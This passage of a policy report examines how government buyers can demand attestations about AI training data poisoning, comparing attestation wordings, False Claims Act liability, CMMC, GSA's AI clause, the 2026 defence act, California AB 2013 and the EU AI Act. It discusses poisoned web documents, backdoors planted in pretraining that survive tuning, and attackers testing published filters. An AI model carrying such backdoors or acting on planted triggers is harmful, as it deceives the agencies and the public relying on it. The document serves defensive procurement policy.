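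### What the security agencies advise

The most direct official advice on such statements is still *AI Data Security*, which the NSA and its partners published in May 2025. It is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that use AI, including US civilian agencies and defence contractors.

The certification they suggest buyers require covers only "known compromised data". They also want base model developers to be able to give assurances about their data and sources, and advise caution about models that come without these assurances.

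The agencies ask a little more of people who compile datasets, who should certify that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material. But this certification is also limited, since it applies at the time of publication and "to the best of their ability".

The NSA and its partners had good reasons for these qualifications. They consider web-crawled data riskier than other large datasets because no trusted curator checks it for malicious edits and no original version exists to hash. They advise organisations that cannot make the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. In the example, that advice applies first to the developer, since the agency is buying a model rather than a dataset. But the agency cannot make the checks itself and depends on the developer having made them.

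The agencies concluded that prescribing precise filtering methods was impractical and called filtering "a best-effort endeavor". Ideally, they wrote, developers would attest to the methods they used and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. An attestation of this kind is probably more useful than a certificate about the data.

### Three wordings compared

Suppose the agency in the example is choosing between three sentences for the developer to sign.

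| Wording | Who could truthfully sign | What would make it false | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The training data is free of poisoned data" | Nobody, for a web corpus of this size | A single poisoned document | That the signer accepts the risk or has not understood it |
| "The training data is free of known compromised data" | Any developer that knows of no problem, even if it never looked | A problem the signer knew about | That the signer is unaware of a problem |
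| "We followed and recorded these collection and filtering steps" | A developer that did so and kept its logs | A skipped step or a missing record | What the developer did, which an expert can assess |

No developer can know that the first sentence is true. Even a detector that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about a million clean documents, and staff would have to find the 250 among them.

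The sentence could still make sense as a guarantee. Firms often promise things they cannot verify, such as that a machine will run for five years, and pay if they are wrong. An agency that wants this kind of guarantee should explicitly ask the developer to promise to cover the cost of any poisoning that is discovered. Developers may well refuse, or charge for it.

The second sentence follows the official advice most closely, but its meaning depends on whose knowledge counts, which the NSA and its partners do not specify. French investigators exposed the Pravda propaganda network in February 2024. If a developer signed in 2025 without checking its data for the network's websites, the statement could be false when "known" means publicly known but true when it means known to the developer.

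The agency can remove the ambiguity by specifying the search. The developer might declare that on 1 June it searched the corpus for every domain on three published lists and deleted the matches. This is a version of the third sentence, because it describes something the developer did.

The third sentence is only as informative as the steps it lists. "We removed duplicates and spam" would be true of nearly every developer, so a buyer would learn little about poisoning from it. Test results would be more useful. For example, a developer could add 1,000 harmless pages, written to resemble poisoned ones, to the raw crawl and report how many got through the filters. This would show how well the filters catch that kind of text, but not kinds that nobody has thought to test.

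A developer can also truthfully attest to following official advice that may give little protection. The NSA and its partners suggested, among other measures, adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples when there are few of them. But later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean data would not stop an attack with 250 poisoned documents.

### The federal software form

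The US government has already tried making suppliers sign statements about how they build their products. In September 2022, Shalanda Young, then head of the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). She told agencies to use third-party software only if its producer attested to following secure development practices from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework.

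A self-attestation was the minimum. Agencies could demand an outside assessment for critical products, and a producer could offer one from an approved assessor instead of signing for itself. A producer that could not vouch for a particular practice had to identify it, document what it did instead to limit the risk, and draw up a plan to fix the gap. The agency could then use the software if it was satisfied with the documents. A similar option would give an AI developer with incomplete records an alternative to signing something untrue or losing the sale.

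The requirement took effect slowly. A second memorandum, M-23-16, extended the deadlines in June 2023, and the government released the common form in March 2024, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts. The Department of Commerce began requiring attestations for new purchases of critical software in June 2024. Under its written procedures, if a producer could neither attest nor provide other documentation, staff had to look for a different product or hold the purchase while the White House considered a waiver.

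Even at its strictest, this system would have given the agency in the example little information about training data. The producer of the finished product signed the form. Components from other firms did not need their own attestations, and the producer only had to attest that it had taken certain steps to limit the risk from them. The budget office reasoned that the producer was best placed to ensure the finished product's security, according to Industrial Cyber's *OMB memo reaffirms secure software development practices, extends timelines for attestation collection*. That reasoning is less plausible for the assistant than for ordinary software, because the assistant's supplier cannot inspect the base model's training data.

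On 23 January 2026 Russell Vought, Young's successor under President Trump, withdrew both memoranda. In M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The new memorandum leaves each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the form, and may require producers by contract to supply a software bill of materials on request. The administration had already dropped a plan to add a requirement to collect the forms to federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

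### Did the form make software safer?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the form worked. Vought gave no data to support the word "unproven", and the form's defenders quoted by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive gave none to show that it had worked. Agencies had also collected the forms for less than two years, a short time in which to see firms change how they build software.

A critic quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* accused the budget office of calling the NIST framework unproven and then referring agencies to it. The accusation is a little unfair, since Vought called "software accounting processes" unproven rather than the security practices themselves. The critic also conceded that the value of self-attestations is debatable.

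The two sides also disagree about how much work the form takes. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that firms with many products and versions still faced a lot of paperwork, and that some agencies sent extra questions. He said some also asked firms to vouch for products that had long been unsupported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the form diverted resources from managing real risks. Nicholas Leiserson, the Biden administration official who later co-wrote the proposal for AI bills of materials, rejected such criticism and said the form takes about three hours to complete.

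Steve Lipner, who runs the software security industry body SAFECode, did not share the critics' complaints. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode had not found the form especially burdensome, because a firm with a mature security programme would already be doing what it described. He also valued having one statement valid across the whole government, because agencies then did not need scarce experts to write their own requirements. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only part of the NIST framework.

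James Lewis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that "the real burden" was firms' fear of liability if they misrepresented their security. If he is right, that fear also produced much of the benefit, because an officer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to check the facts before signing. Leiserson argued that the form made it easier to bring a claim against a vendor that failed to meet its obligations.

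The case for a common form is stronger for base models than for most software, because dozens of suppliers may rely on the same developer. If every agency wrote its own questions about training data, the same few data teams would have to answer them all. Schwartz warned that if agencies take very different approaches, firms could face more work without security necessarily improving.

### Liability under the False Claims Act

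The main federal law behind such claims is the False Claims Act. It lets the US government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a firm that knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement that matters to one. Private individuals, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share. For a case based on an attestation, the government generally has to show three things:

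- **Falsity:** the statement or the claim for payment was untrue.
- **Knowledge:** the firm knew this, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. An innocent mistake is not enough.
- **Materiality:** the falsehood could influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court treated continued payment by a government that knows of a violation as strong evidence that the violation was not material.

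A recent settlement over network security shows how these tests apply. LOGZONE, a logistics firm in Alabama, had two Navy contracts that required it to implement 110 NIST security requirements. In October 2021 it gave itself the top score of 110, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026). In February 2024 government assessors scored it at −170, on a scale that goes down to −203.

The gap between the scores supported the allegation of falsity. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*, the government also alleged that LOGZONE had certified compliance knowing it had not fully implemented the controls. The contracts required those controls, which would have helped the government prove materiality.

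LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, about three quarters of the roughly $682,000 it had received under the contracts. No court ruled on the claims, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes them as allegations only.

In September 2026 the Justice Department announced that Honeywell Aerospace would pay $2,042,518 in a similar case (Wulf, Belk and Tarosky, *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gap*, 2026). The government contended that the firm had knowingly submitted false claims between April 2020 and December 2023, while two of its networks fell short of the same NIST standard. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) contains no admission of liability. Government assessors had found LOGZONE's problems, but this case began with a lawsuit by a former employee, who received about $376,000, according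 to *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026), a page by Bright Defense, a security firm that sells compliance services.

Government assessors or an employee could discover that an attestation about training data is false, but an employee seems more likely to do so. Assessors can test a contractor's network against a published list of controls, but they have no comparable list for a training corpus and usually no access to it. An engineer at the developer, however, would know if someone had switched off a filter.

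The developer in the example has no contract with the agency, but the Act also covers anyone who causes another firm to submit a false claim. The developer could be liable if it knowingly gave the supplier a false statement to pass on. A supplier that passed the statement on in good faith probably would not be liable.

### What the word "known" costs the buyer

Suppose researchers find 250 poisoned documents in the developer's corpus two years after the purchase. The developer did not know about them when it signed the statement.

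If the supplier had signed the first sentence, "free of poisoned data", its statement would have been false from the start. The agency would still have to prove the supplier's knowledge to use the False Claims Act. But if the sentence was a term of the contract, the agency could probably claim for breach, which usually does not depend on what the supplier knew.

If the developer had signed the second sentence, "free of known compromised data", the statement would have been true, and the agency could not sue for breach or for a false statement. To show that the statement was false, the agency would have to prove what people at the developer knew on the day they signed, probably from internal messages that it has no right to see. The word "known" therefore narrows what the developer asserts and removes most of the agency's remedy.

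A statement that covers only known problems also gives the developer a reason not to search its data. The False Claims Act normally covers firms that deliberately avoid the truth, but a developer that never searched may truthfully say that it knows of nothing wrong. A court might read "known" to include what the developer chose not to find out, but an agency should write a clearer sentence rather than rely on that reading.

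A duty to update the statement partly solves this problem. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million over alleged security failings. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE*, this was the first settlement of its kind based on a contractor's failure to promptly correct its own security score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one. If the AI contract included a similar duty, a developer that learned of the 250 documents would have to tell the agency, and staying silent would itself be a breach.

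The third sentence is easier to enforce. If logs show that a filter did not run on a tenth of the corpus, the statement is false whether or not any poisoned text got through. The developer ran the pipeline, so it would struggle to claim it didn't know. Materiality would depend partly on the agency's own conduct. If the agency had accepted blank provenance fields for years and kept paying, a court might doubt that the filtering steps mattered to it.

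### Self-assessment and outside assessment

The Pentagon has spent years trying to decide how far to trust contractors' own statements about network security. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew lessons from that history for AI purchasing. At first, contractors simply attested that they were secure. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they had not implemented many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Nine is a small sample, but the finding led the Pentagon to rank assessments by how much confidence they deserve.

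The same ranking could apply to the example's training data.

| Confidence | How the Pentagon assesses a network | Possible equivalent for the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The contractor assesses itself | The developer signs a statement |
| Medium | Officials review the security plan and interview the contractor | Officials review the filtering records and question the data team |
| High | Officials check on site that the controls are in place | Officials rerun the filters on a sample of the crawl and compare the results |

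The Pentagon then designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to make more contractors undergo outside assessment. In the first phase, which began in November 2025, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information assess themselves against the 110 NIST requirements every three years and affirm their compliance every year. In the second phase, due to begin on 10 November 2026, many of them would have needed a certificate from an independent assessor.

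The Pentagon suspended that phase before it began, with immediate effect on 13 July 2026, as the Department of War's *About CMMC* confirms. Self-assessments continue, along with some assessments by government staff. Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026) quotes the Pentagon describing the scheme as "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand its supplier base rapidly. The suspension did not reduce contractors' exposure to the False Claims Act, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

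A shortage of assessors was one reason. Bright Defense reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told reporters in July that more than 100,000 firms still needed an outside assessment and only about 100 assessors were available. Experts had said in May that the scheme needed thousands of assessors, according to *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026).

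Schoemaker put the cost of self-assessment at about $14,300 a year per company and of outside assessment with certification at about $37,000, not counting the security work needed to pass.

In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. Their doubt is a reason not to rely on self-assessment alone. That same month, Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard (Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*).

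The Pentagon's review received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). These came largely from contractors that would have had to pay for the assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

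The shortage of assessors would matter less for base models, because far fewer than 100,000 firms train them. One outside assessment of the developer in the example could serve every agency that buys a product built on its model. It would also cost little compared with training the model.

An assessor could confirm that a developer had followed its own stated steps, but would have no agreed standard for judging whether those steps were good enough. CMMC has 110 written requirements, while the NSA and its partners thought it impractical even to prescribe filtering methods for web data.

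A certificate would also go out of date. SC Media reported that Davies wants CMMC to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time. Training data changes at least as often as a contractor's network. If an assessor approved the developer's pipeline in January and the developer trained a new version on pages crawled in June, the certificate would not cover those pages.

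## What United States agencies require

Federal rules on buying AI mainly cover how the government's own data is handled, including who may read what agency staff type into a chatbot and whether a developer may train on it. They require much less information about the data used to train the model before the agency bought it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it covers on training data | Poisoning mentioned? |
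|---|---|---|---|
| Army plan for an AI bill of materials (2023) | Nobody, since the Army dropped it in 2024 | An outline of the data behind each algorithm | Officials cited it as a worry |
| White House memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | Federal agencies | Limits on training commercial models with government data | No |
| White House memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | Federal agencies that buy language models | Model, system or data cards | No |
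| GSA clause 552.239-7001 (October 2026) | Suppliers whose contracts contain it | No duty to disclose it among the main terms | Not among the main terms |
| Sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence authorization act | The Pentagon, which must then set rules for contractors | Security rules that extend to development data | Yes, as a supply chain risk |
| California's AB 2013 (2026) | Developers that offer generative AI to Californians | A public summary of the datasets | No |

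### The Army's plan for an AI bill of materials

The Army came closest to asking every AI contractor about training data. At a conference in Georgia in August 2023, its deputy acquisition chief, Young Bang, sought industry's views on a plan to make companies submit an AI bill of materials. Colin Demarest reported in the trade publication C4ISRNET that prospective contractors would have to show the Army what went into their algorithms and the supply chains behind them. Bang called the documents "critical" but invited companies to say if a particular requirement would make the plan unworkable. The Army was then running at least 232 of the Pentagon's 685 or more AI projects, so the plan could have covered a large share of military AI.

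The Army had planned to ask companies for a software bill of materials with added AI-specific items, including an outline of the training data. Companies objected that the documents would expose their intellectual property, and in 2024 Bang told reporters that the Army would ask for a "summary card" instead. He compared it to a baseball card with "certain stats about the algorithm", according to Breaking Defense.

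The Army was still worried about poisoned data. Bang's alternative was to bring commercial models into an environment that the Army controls, then test them and retrain them on military data. He argued that poisoned datasets and hidden malicious code were easier to keep out when the Pentagon owned the environment. Project Linchpin, the programme to build it, had by then awarded two contracts, together worth at most $2 million, for tools to vet AI.

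A controlled environment protects the Army's own tuning data, but it offers much less protection against data poisoning that occurred during a commercial model's pretraining. Hu and colleagues showed in experiments that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later tuning, so Army testers who did not know the trigger could have approved a poisoned model.

### The secrecy objection

Bang assured companies in both years that the Army had no plans to reverse-engineer their products, but they still have some reason for concern. Developers spend a lot of money working out which pages to keep and which to repeat, and a competitor who saw those choices could skip some of that work. A list of sources would also help copyright owners decide whom to sue.

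Security is another argument for secrecy. Graf and colleagues could measure how much planted text gets through the Olmo filters because the Olmo team had published its tools. An attacker could run the same test before an attack, but would find it harder if the developer kept its filters private.

The government can keep suppliers' documents from competitors by reading them in confidence, provided that nothing leaks. The first draft of GSA's AI clause took this approach. Suppliers would provide documentation "under appropriate confidentiality protections", and the government could not release it unless the law specifically required it to. But someone at the agency must be able to judge the documents, and an office that buys software to answer letters is unlikely to employ such a person.

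The Army's own solution was a summary, which discloses little. A description such as "Web text, filtered for quality" protects the vendor's methods, but an investigator could not use it to find out whether the training data included a particular website.

The developer could also let an independent inspector examine the data on its premises and report only the findings. The data would stay there, but the developer would have to give an outsider access to all of it.

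Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish a whole corpus, but a fairly weak reason not to answer a specific question about it. If the agency in the example asked how many of the one billion documents came from the Pravda network's websites, the answer would be a single number that would tell a competitor almost nothing about how to build a model. A developer that will not give that number even under a confidentiality agreement is probably not just protecting trade secrets, and may not have the records to work it out.

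### The White House memoranda

Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, is the Office of Management and Budget's general guidance on buying AI. Agencies must follow it and include its terms in their contracts. Its main rule on training data is that contracts must prohibit vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency explicitly consents.

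Contractors have used the memorandum to argue against broad requirements. In its August 2026 comments to GSA, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement quoted the memorandum's instruction for agencies to "communicate clear and specific requirements" that make it easy for vendors to offer good products. The same instruction supports asking a precise question about training data, such as "Which of these 190 domains are in your corpus?", because it is clearer and more specific than a request for "transparency".

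M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, implements a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must obtain basic documents from the vendor, including "model, system, and/or data cards".

The memorandum treats model cards, system cards and data cards as alternatives, although they describe different things. A model card describes a trained model and its test results, a system card describes a whole product and its safeguards, and a data card describes a dataset. The supplier in the example could therefore comply by sending a model card. Developers of commercial models often cover training data in only a few sentences of such a card, for instance by saying that it came from public web pages and licensed sources, in which case the agency would learn nothing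 new about the data.

Agencies can ask for more under M-26-04, but the executive order directed the Office of Management and Budget to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose model weights or "other sensitive technical data". A developer that considers its list of sources sensitive could cite that line.

Neither memorandum is a security rule, though M-26-04 is relevant to one kind of poisoning. A propaganda network that seeds the web with false claims is trying to make models less truthful, so an agency checking for truthfulness could reasonably ask about the network's sites. But a model with a backdoor can be accurate and neutral in every test the agency runs.

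The memoranda could still have legal consequences for suppliers. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the budget office has declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", which would help the government prove materiality under the False Claims Act. The government would also have to prove that a statement was false, and a card with only a vague sentence about web pages contains little that could be false.

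### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's clause matters more to suppliers than either memorandum because they sign it, and many other agencies buy on GSA's terms.

The clause went through two public drafts. The first, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), drew comments from industry in March. GSA published the second in June and announced the final text on 28 September, according to the law firm Covington.

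| Subject | First draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | All contracts for AI | Contracts where a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Other firms in the chain | The contractor answers for them | The contractor must obtain attestations from the developer, operator, integrator and service provider | Terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
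| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must make the most of American models | Limits on foreign control, with an exception for fully open models |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

The first draft had the broadest documentation requirement. On request, a supplier would have had to provide system cards or their equivalent, known biases and limitations, testing methods, and "any other information necessary" for the agency to evaluate the system's risks. The nine-page draft did not mention pretraining data or poisoning. An agency could have argued that it needed to know the sources of the training data to judge risk. But the provision covered only "existing commercial documentation", so a developer that had never listed its sources would have had no list to provide.

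In June GSA narrowed the request. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets among the new protections for contractors. Many large developers regard their training data as a trade secret, so the exception could have let them withhold the information that a buyer worried about data poisoning would want. The June draft did mention training data, Alston & Bird noted, but as one way a developer might build ideological judgments into a model, which the draft prohibited.

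GSA also asked the public five questions about the June draft. The last was about foreign ownership, but it came close to the subject of poisoning. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA asked whether the clause dealt adequately with changes to a model that could covertly affect its outputs or the government's decisions. Poisoning can occur without foreign ownership, because someone who plants a few hundred web pages owns no part of the supply chain, and the developer that collects the pages may be entirely American.

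Contractors mainly objected that they could not vouch for a model somebody else had made. The June draft would have required a contractor to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition replied that developers typically do not share this information with downstream customers. It wanted GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain it, and to excuse contractors when a developer refuses to disclose proprietary information.

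That seems fair to a small integrator with no influence over a large developer, but it would leave nobody in breach if the developer refused to disclose. An agency that accepts such a term should at least require the contractor to report any refusal before the contract is signed, while the agency can still choose another product.

### How the final clause binds suppliers

GSA issued the final text in memorandum RGO-2026-01 as a class deviation, an approved departure from its published regulations. Jeffrey Koses (2026) explained in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that GSA's purchasing staff may use a deviation's new language as soon as it appears and must use it from the effective date. For the AI clause, that date was 19 October 2026. The language stays in force until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, which includes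 another round of public comment.

The clause is binding, with two gaps. Koses's memorandum applies to purchases by GSA's own contracting offices, so an agency that runs its own competition outside GSA's contracts has to write its own terms. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add the clause. If the agency in the example signed in August 2026, its contract may well not include it.

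None of the main terms in GSA's AI contract clause requires a supplier to disclose what a base model was trained on. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes duties concerning government data, oversight of subcontractors, notices and documentation, and mentions training datasets only in the definitions of open models. The summary may omit lesser provisions that help, so a buyer should also read the full text in RGO-2026-01. Even so, an agency that wants information about pretraining data should plan to request it separately.

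### Who has to attest

Under the final clause, a contractor demonstrates compliance by passing the terms down to subcontractors, collecting attestations from them and documenting how it vetted them. Unlike the provenance attestations that the NSA and its partners recommended, these attest that the subcontractor has followed the clause, which is mostly about protecting the government's data. A subcontractor could therefore sign truthfully without knowing anything about the web pages used to train the model.

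The final text also changed who must sign. The June draft would have required an attestation from the model's developer. The final text defines a subcontractor as a firm that both supplies something for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," one of its executives wrote in a comment that Will quoted.

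That makes sense for protecting the agency's letters. In the example, the cloud company runs the model and sees every letter, so the terms apply to it. The developer trained the model and handed it over. If the developer never handles the letters, the definition doesn't cover it, even though it is the only firm in the chain that knows what the billion documents were.

GSA also cannot simply change its standard terms to require the signed training data certificate that the NSA and its partners suggested. Under the regulations in Koses's memorandum, GSA may require a certification from a contractor only if a federal statute on certifications allows it. Broadly, either Congress must have imposed the requirement or GSA must get a senior official to approve a written justification.

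### What suppliers must report

The final clause requires a contractor to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's outputs markedly more biased, weakens its safeguards, or degrades its performance or truthfulness.

Both duties could alert an agency to some effects of poisoning. The table applies them to the agency's assistant.

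| Event | Must the supplier tell the agency? |
|---|---|
| A subcontractor mishandles the agency's letters in serious breach of the clause | Yes, within 72 hours |
| A new version of the model gives markedly less truthful answers | Yes, within seven days |
| A new version contains a backdoor but answers ordinary questions as well as before | Probably not, because nobody has noticed a decline |
| Researchers find poisoned pages in the data behind a model that has not changed | Not clearly, because there has been neither a change nor an obvious violation |

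Provenance records are most useful in the last case. To benefit from them, the agency would need its own contract term, such as a duty to report any credible evidence of training data poisoning within 72 hours, even if the model has not changed.

An agency that learns of a problem can act quickly under the final clause, which lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance issues. If investigators exposed a poisoned pension website, the agency could switch off the assistant that afternoon without first showing that any answer had been wrong.

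The government may also run its own automated tests of a model's truthfulness, bias and safety. A test on pension rules might detect a planted falsehood, but only if it includes a question about the rule that was falsified.

### Fully open and open-weight models

Training data affects a supplier's duties in one part of the clause. GSA distinguishes fully open models from open-weight models, whose training data and code are not public. Contractors do not have to pass the limits on foreign origin, ownership and control down to fully open models or other open-source components. Open-weight models do not get this exception, Will reported.

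The exception followed months of complaints about open models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI among the main objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the June draft's flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

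The final definition of a subcontractor removes much of that difficulty, because a publisher that only posts weights online handles no government data. A supplier that wanted to build on Qwen3, the Chinese open-weight model mentioned earlier, would still have to deal with the rules on foreign control.

GSA framed the exception around foreign control, but treating the two kinds of model differently also makes sense for poisoning. Researchers can search public training datasets for a newly exposed website without asking permission, which they cannot do when only a model's weights are public.

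Open training data lets people check for poisoned pages, but somebody still has to find them. An attacker can also inspect the data and confirm that the planted pages got in. An agency that chooses a fully open model should therefore ask who has searched the data and what they were looking for.

The clause also gives American developers hardly any reason to publish their data, because they have little to gain from an exception to rules on foreign control.

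### Supporters and critics

Reactions to the final text were mostly warmer than those to the drafts. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) quoted Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, calling the final text "a significant improvement". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was relieved that GSA had cut most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. She also welcomed a new definition protecting information that reveals how the government works.

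Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she found unclear. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw many improvements but thought some terms could still keep firms out of the public sector. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the June proposal.

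The argument was about ideology, the burden on contractors and the safety of government data. Industry had strong reasons to resist disclosure, and the civil liberties groups focused on the politics of bias. No comparable group took up poisoned training data, which may be partly why the clause does so little about it.

### The 2026 defence authorization act

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy, has two sections on AI security. Section 1512 orders the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of its AI systems, covering threats such as model tampering and supply chain attacks. It also required a report to Congress by the end of August 2026.

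Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of security standards for the AI it acquires from contractors, and then to write the requirements into its purchasing rules. Congress listed the risks that the framework must address, including supply chain risks such as data poisoning and counterfeit parts. It also defined the covered technology broadly, to include source code, model weights and the data used to develop a system.

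These two points make section 1513 the strongest federal basis for asking about training data. Because the law covers development data as well as the finished model, the Pentagon can set requirements for the training corpus. If it covered only the finished model, a contractor could comply by protecting the weights.

The requirement's effect depends largely on how the Pentagon interprets securing that data. It could mean that the contractor encrypts the corpus, limits who can open it and logs every change. Those controls would help against an insider who tampers with documents after collection, but not against a page that was already poisoned when the crawler saved it. For its mention of "poisoning" to have much effect, the framework would also need requirements for how developers choose sources, filter pages and record where each document came from.

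Neither section imposes duties on a contractor until the Pentagon writes them into its regulations and contracts, and a developer two contracts away is bound only if those duties flow down to it. Congress also wanted the framework to build on existing schemes such as CMMC where feasible. That would spare contractors a second compliance process, but the Pentagon has suspended the phase of CMMC that relied on independent assessors, so contractors might again be attesting to their own compliance.

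The defence act does not apply to the purchase in the example because the agency is civilian, but the agency could still borrow the act's definition. If the contract counts "data used in development" as part of the product, the supplier would find it harder to argue that a question about the corpus falls outside the contract.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which came into force on 1 January 2026, requires a developer that makes a generative AI system available to Californians to post a high-level summary of its training data on its website. This duty applies whether or not a government agency buys the system. The summary covers matters such as the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, how it cleaned them, and whether they include personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. Some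 systems are exempt, including those built only for national security.

The law applies directly to the developer, however many contracts separate it from a buyer. If the developer in the example also offers its model to the public in California, the agency can read the summary before talking to any supplier. It could then compare the supplier's account with the summary and ask about any differences.

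But the term "high-level" lets the developer leave out a lot of detail. A description such as "About one billion web pages, collected by crawling between 2019 and 2025" might satisfy much of the law, and it would be equally accurate with or without the 250 poisoned pages.

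## What European, British and other governments require

The European Union also makes developers publish a summary of their training data, on a form much more detailed than California's law requires. A different part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, addresses data poisoning but does not apply until December 2027. Britain's code of practice is voluntary, but it describes the record an investigator would most want, with the address of each scraped page and the time the developer collected it.

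### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act puts duties on two of the firms in the example purchase. The developer is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's term for a base model. The supplier is the provider of an AI system, and it has duties about training data only if the system is "high-risk". Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people will use it for.

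| Provision | Who must comply | Duty concerning training data | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Supplier of a high-risk system | Manage data properly, including its origin, collection, cleaning and possible bias | No |
| Article 15 | Supplier of a high-risk system | Protect the system against attacks, including data poisoning | No |
| Annex IV | Supplier of a high-risk system | Keep a technical file on the datasets' provenance, selection and cleaning | No |
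| Annex XI | Developer | Keep a similar file on the model for the authorities | Yes |
| Annex XII | Developer | Give a shorter file to firms that build on the model | Yes |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Developer | Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

Suppliers were due to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026. The EU postponed these duties in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first. The EU did not postpone the duties on developers of base models.

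The agency's assistant would be high-risk if staff used it to assess whether somebody qualifies for a benefit, because the Act lists that purpose. It probably wouldn't be high-risk if they used it only to draft general replies about pension rules.

Article 15 is the Act's most direct provision on poisoning. It requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate a system's training data or the pre-trained components used in training. From December 2027, the supplier of a high-risk assistant would therefore need some way to address the possibility that its base model had a backdoor. Article 10 requires the data itself to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". A supplier that has never seen the billion documents in the training data would struggle to show that it meets either requirement.

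Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring the supplier of a high-risk system and the firms that provide its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs. This is similar to a flow-down clause, but it does not specify what the developer must disclose about individual web pages.

A public buyer can make more immediate use of Annex XII. It entitles the supplier to the developer's documentation on the type, provenance and curation of the training data, even if the assistant is not high-risk. The agency could require the supplier to pass this on, subject to any confidentiality terms. The longer Annex XI file also covers measures to detect unsuitable data sources, but the developer has to give it only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Publishers of free and open-source models do not have to produce either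 file unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### The public summary, field by field

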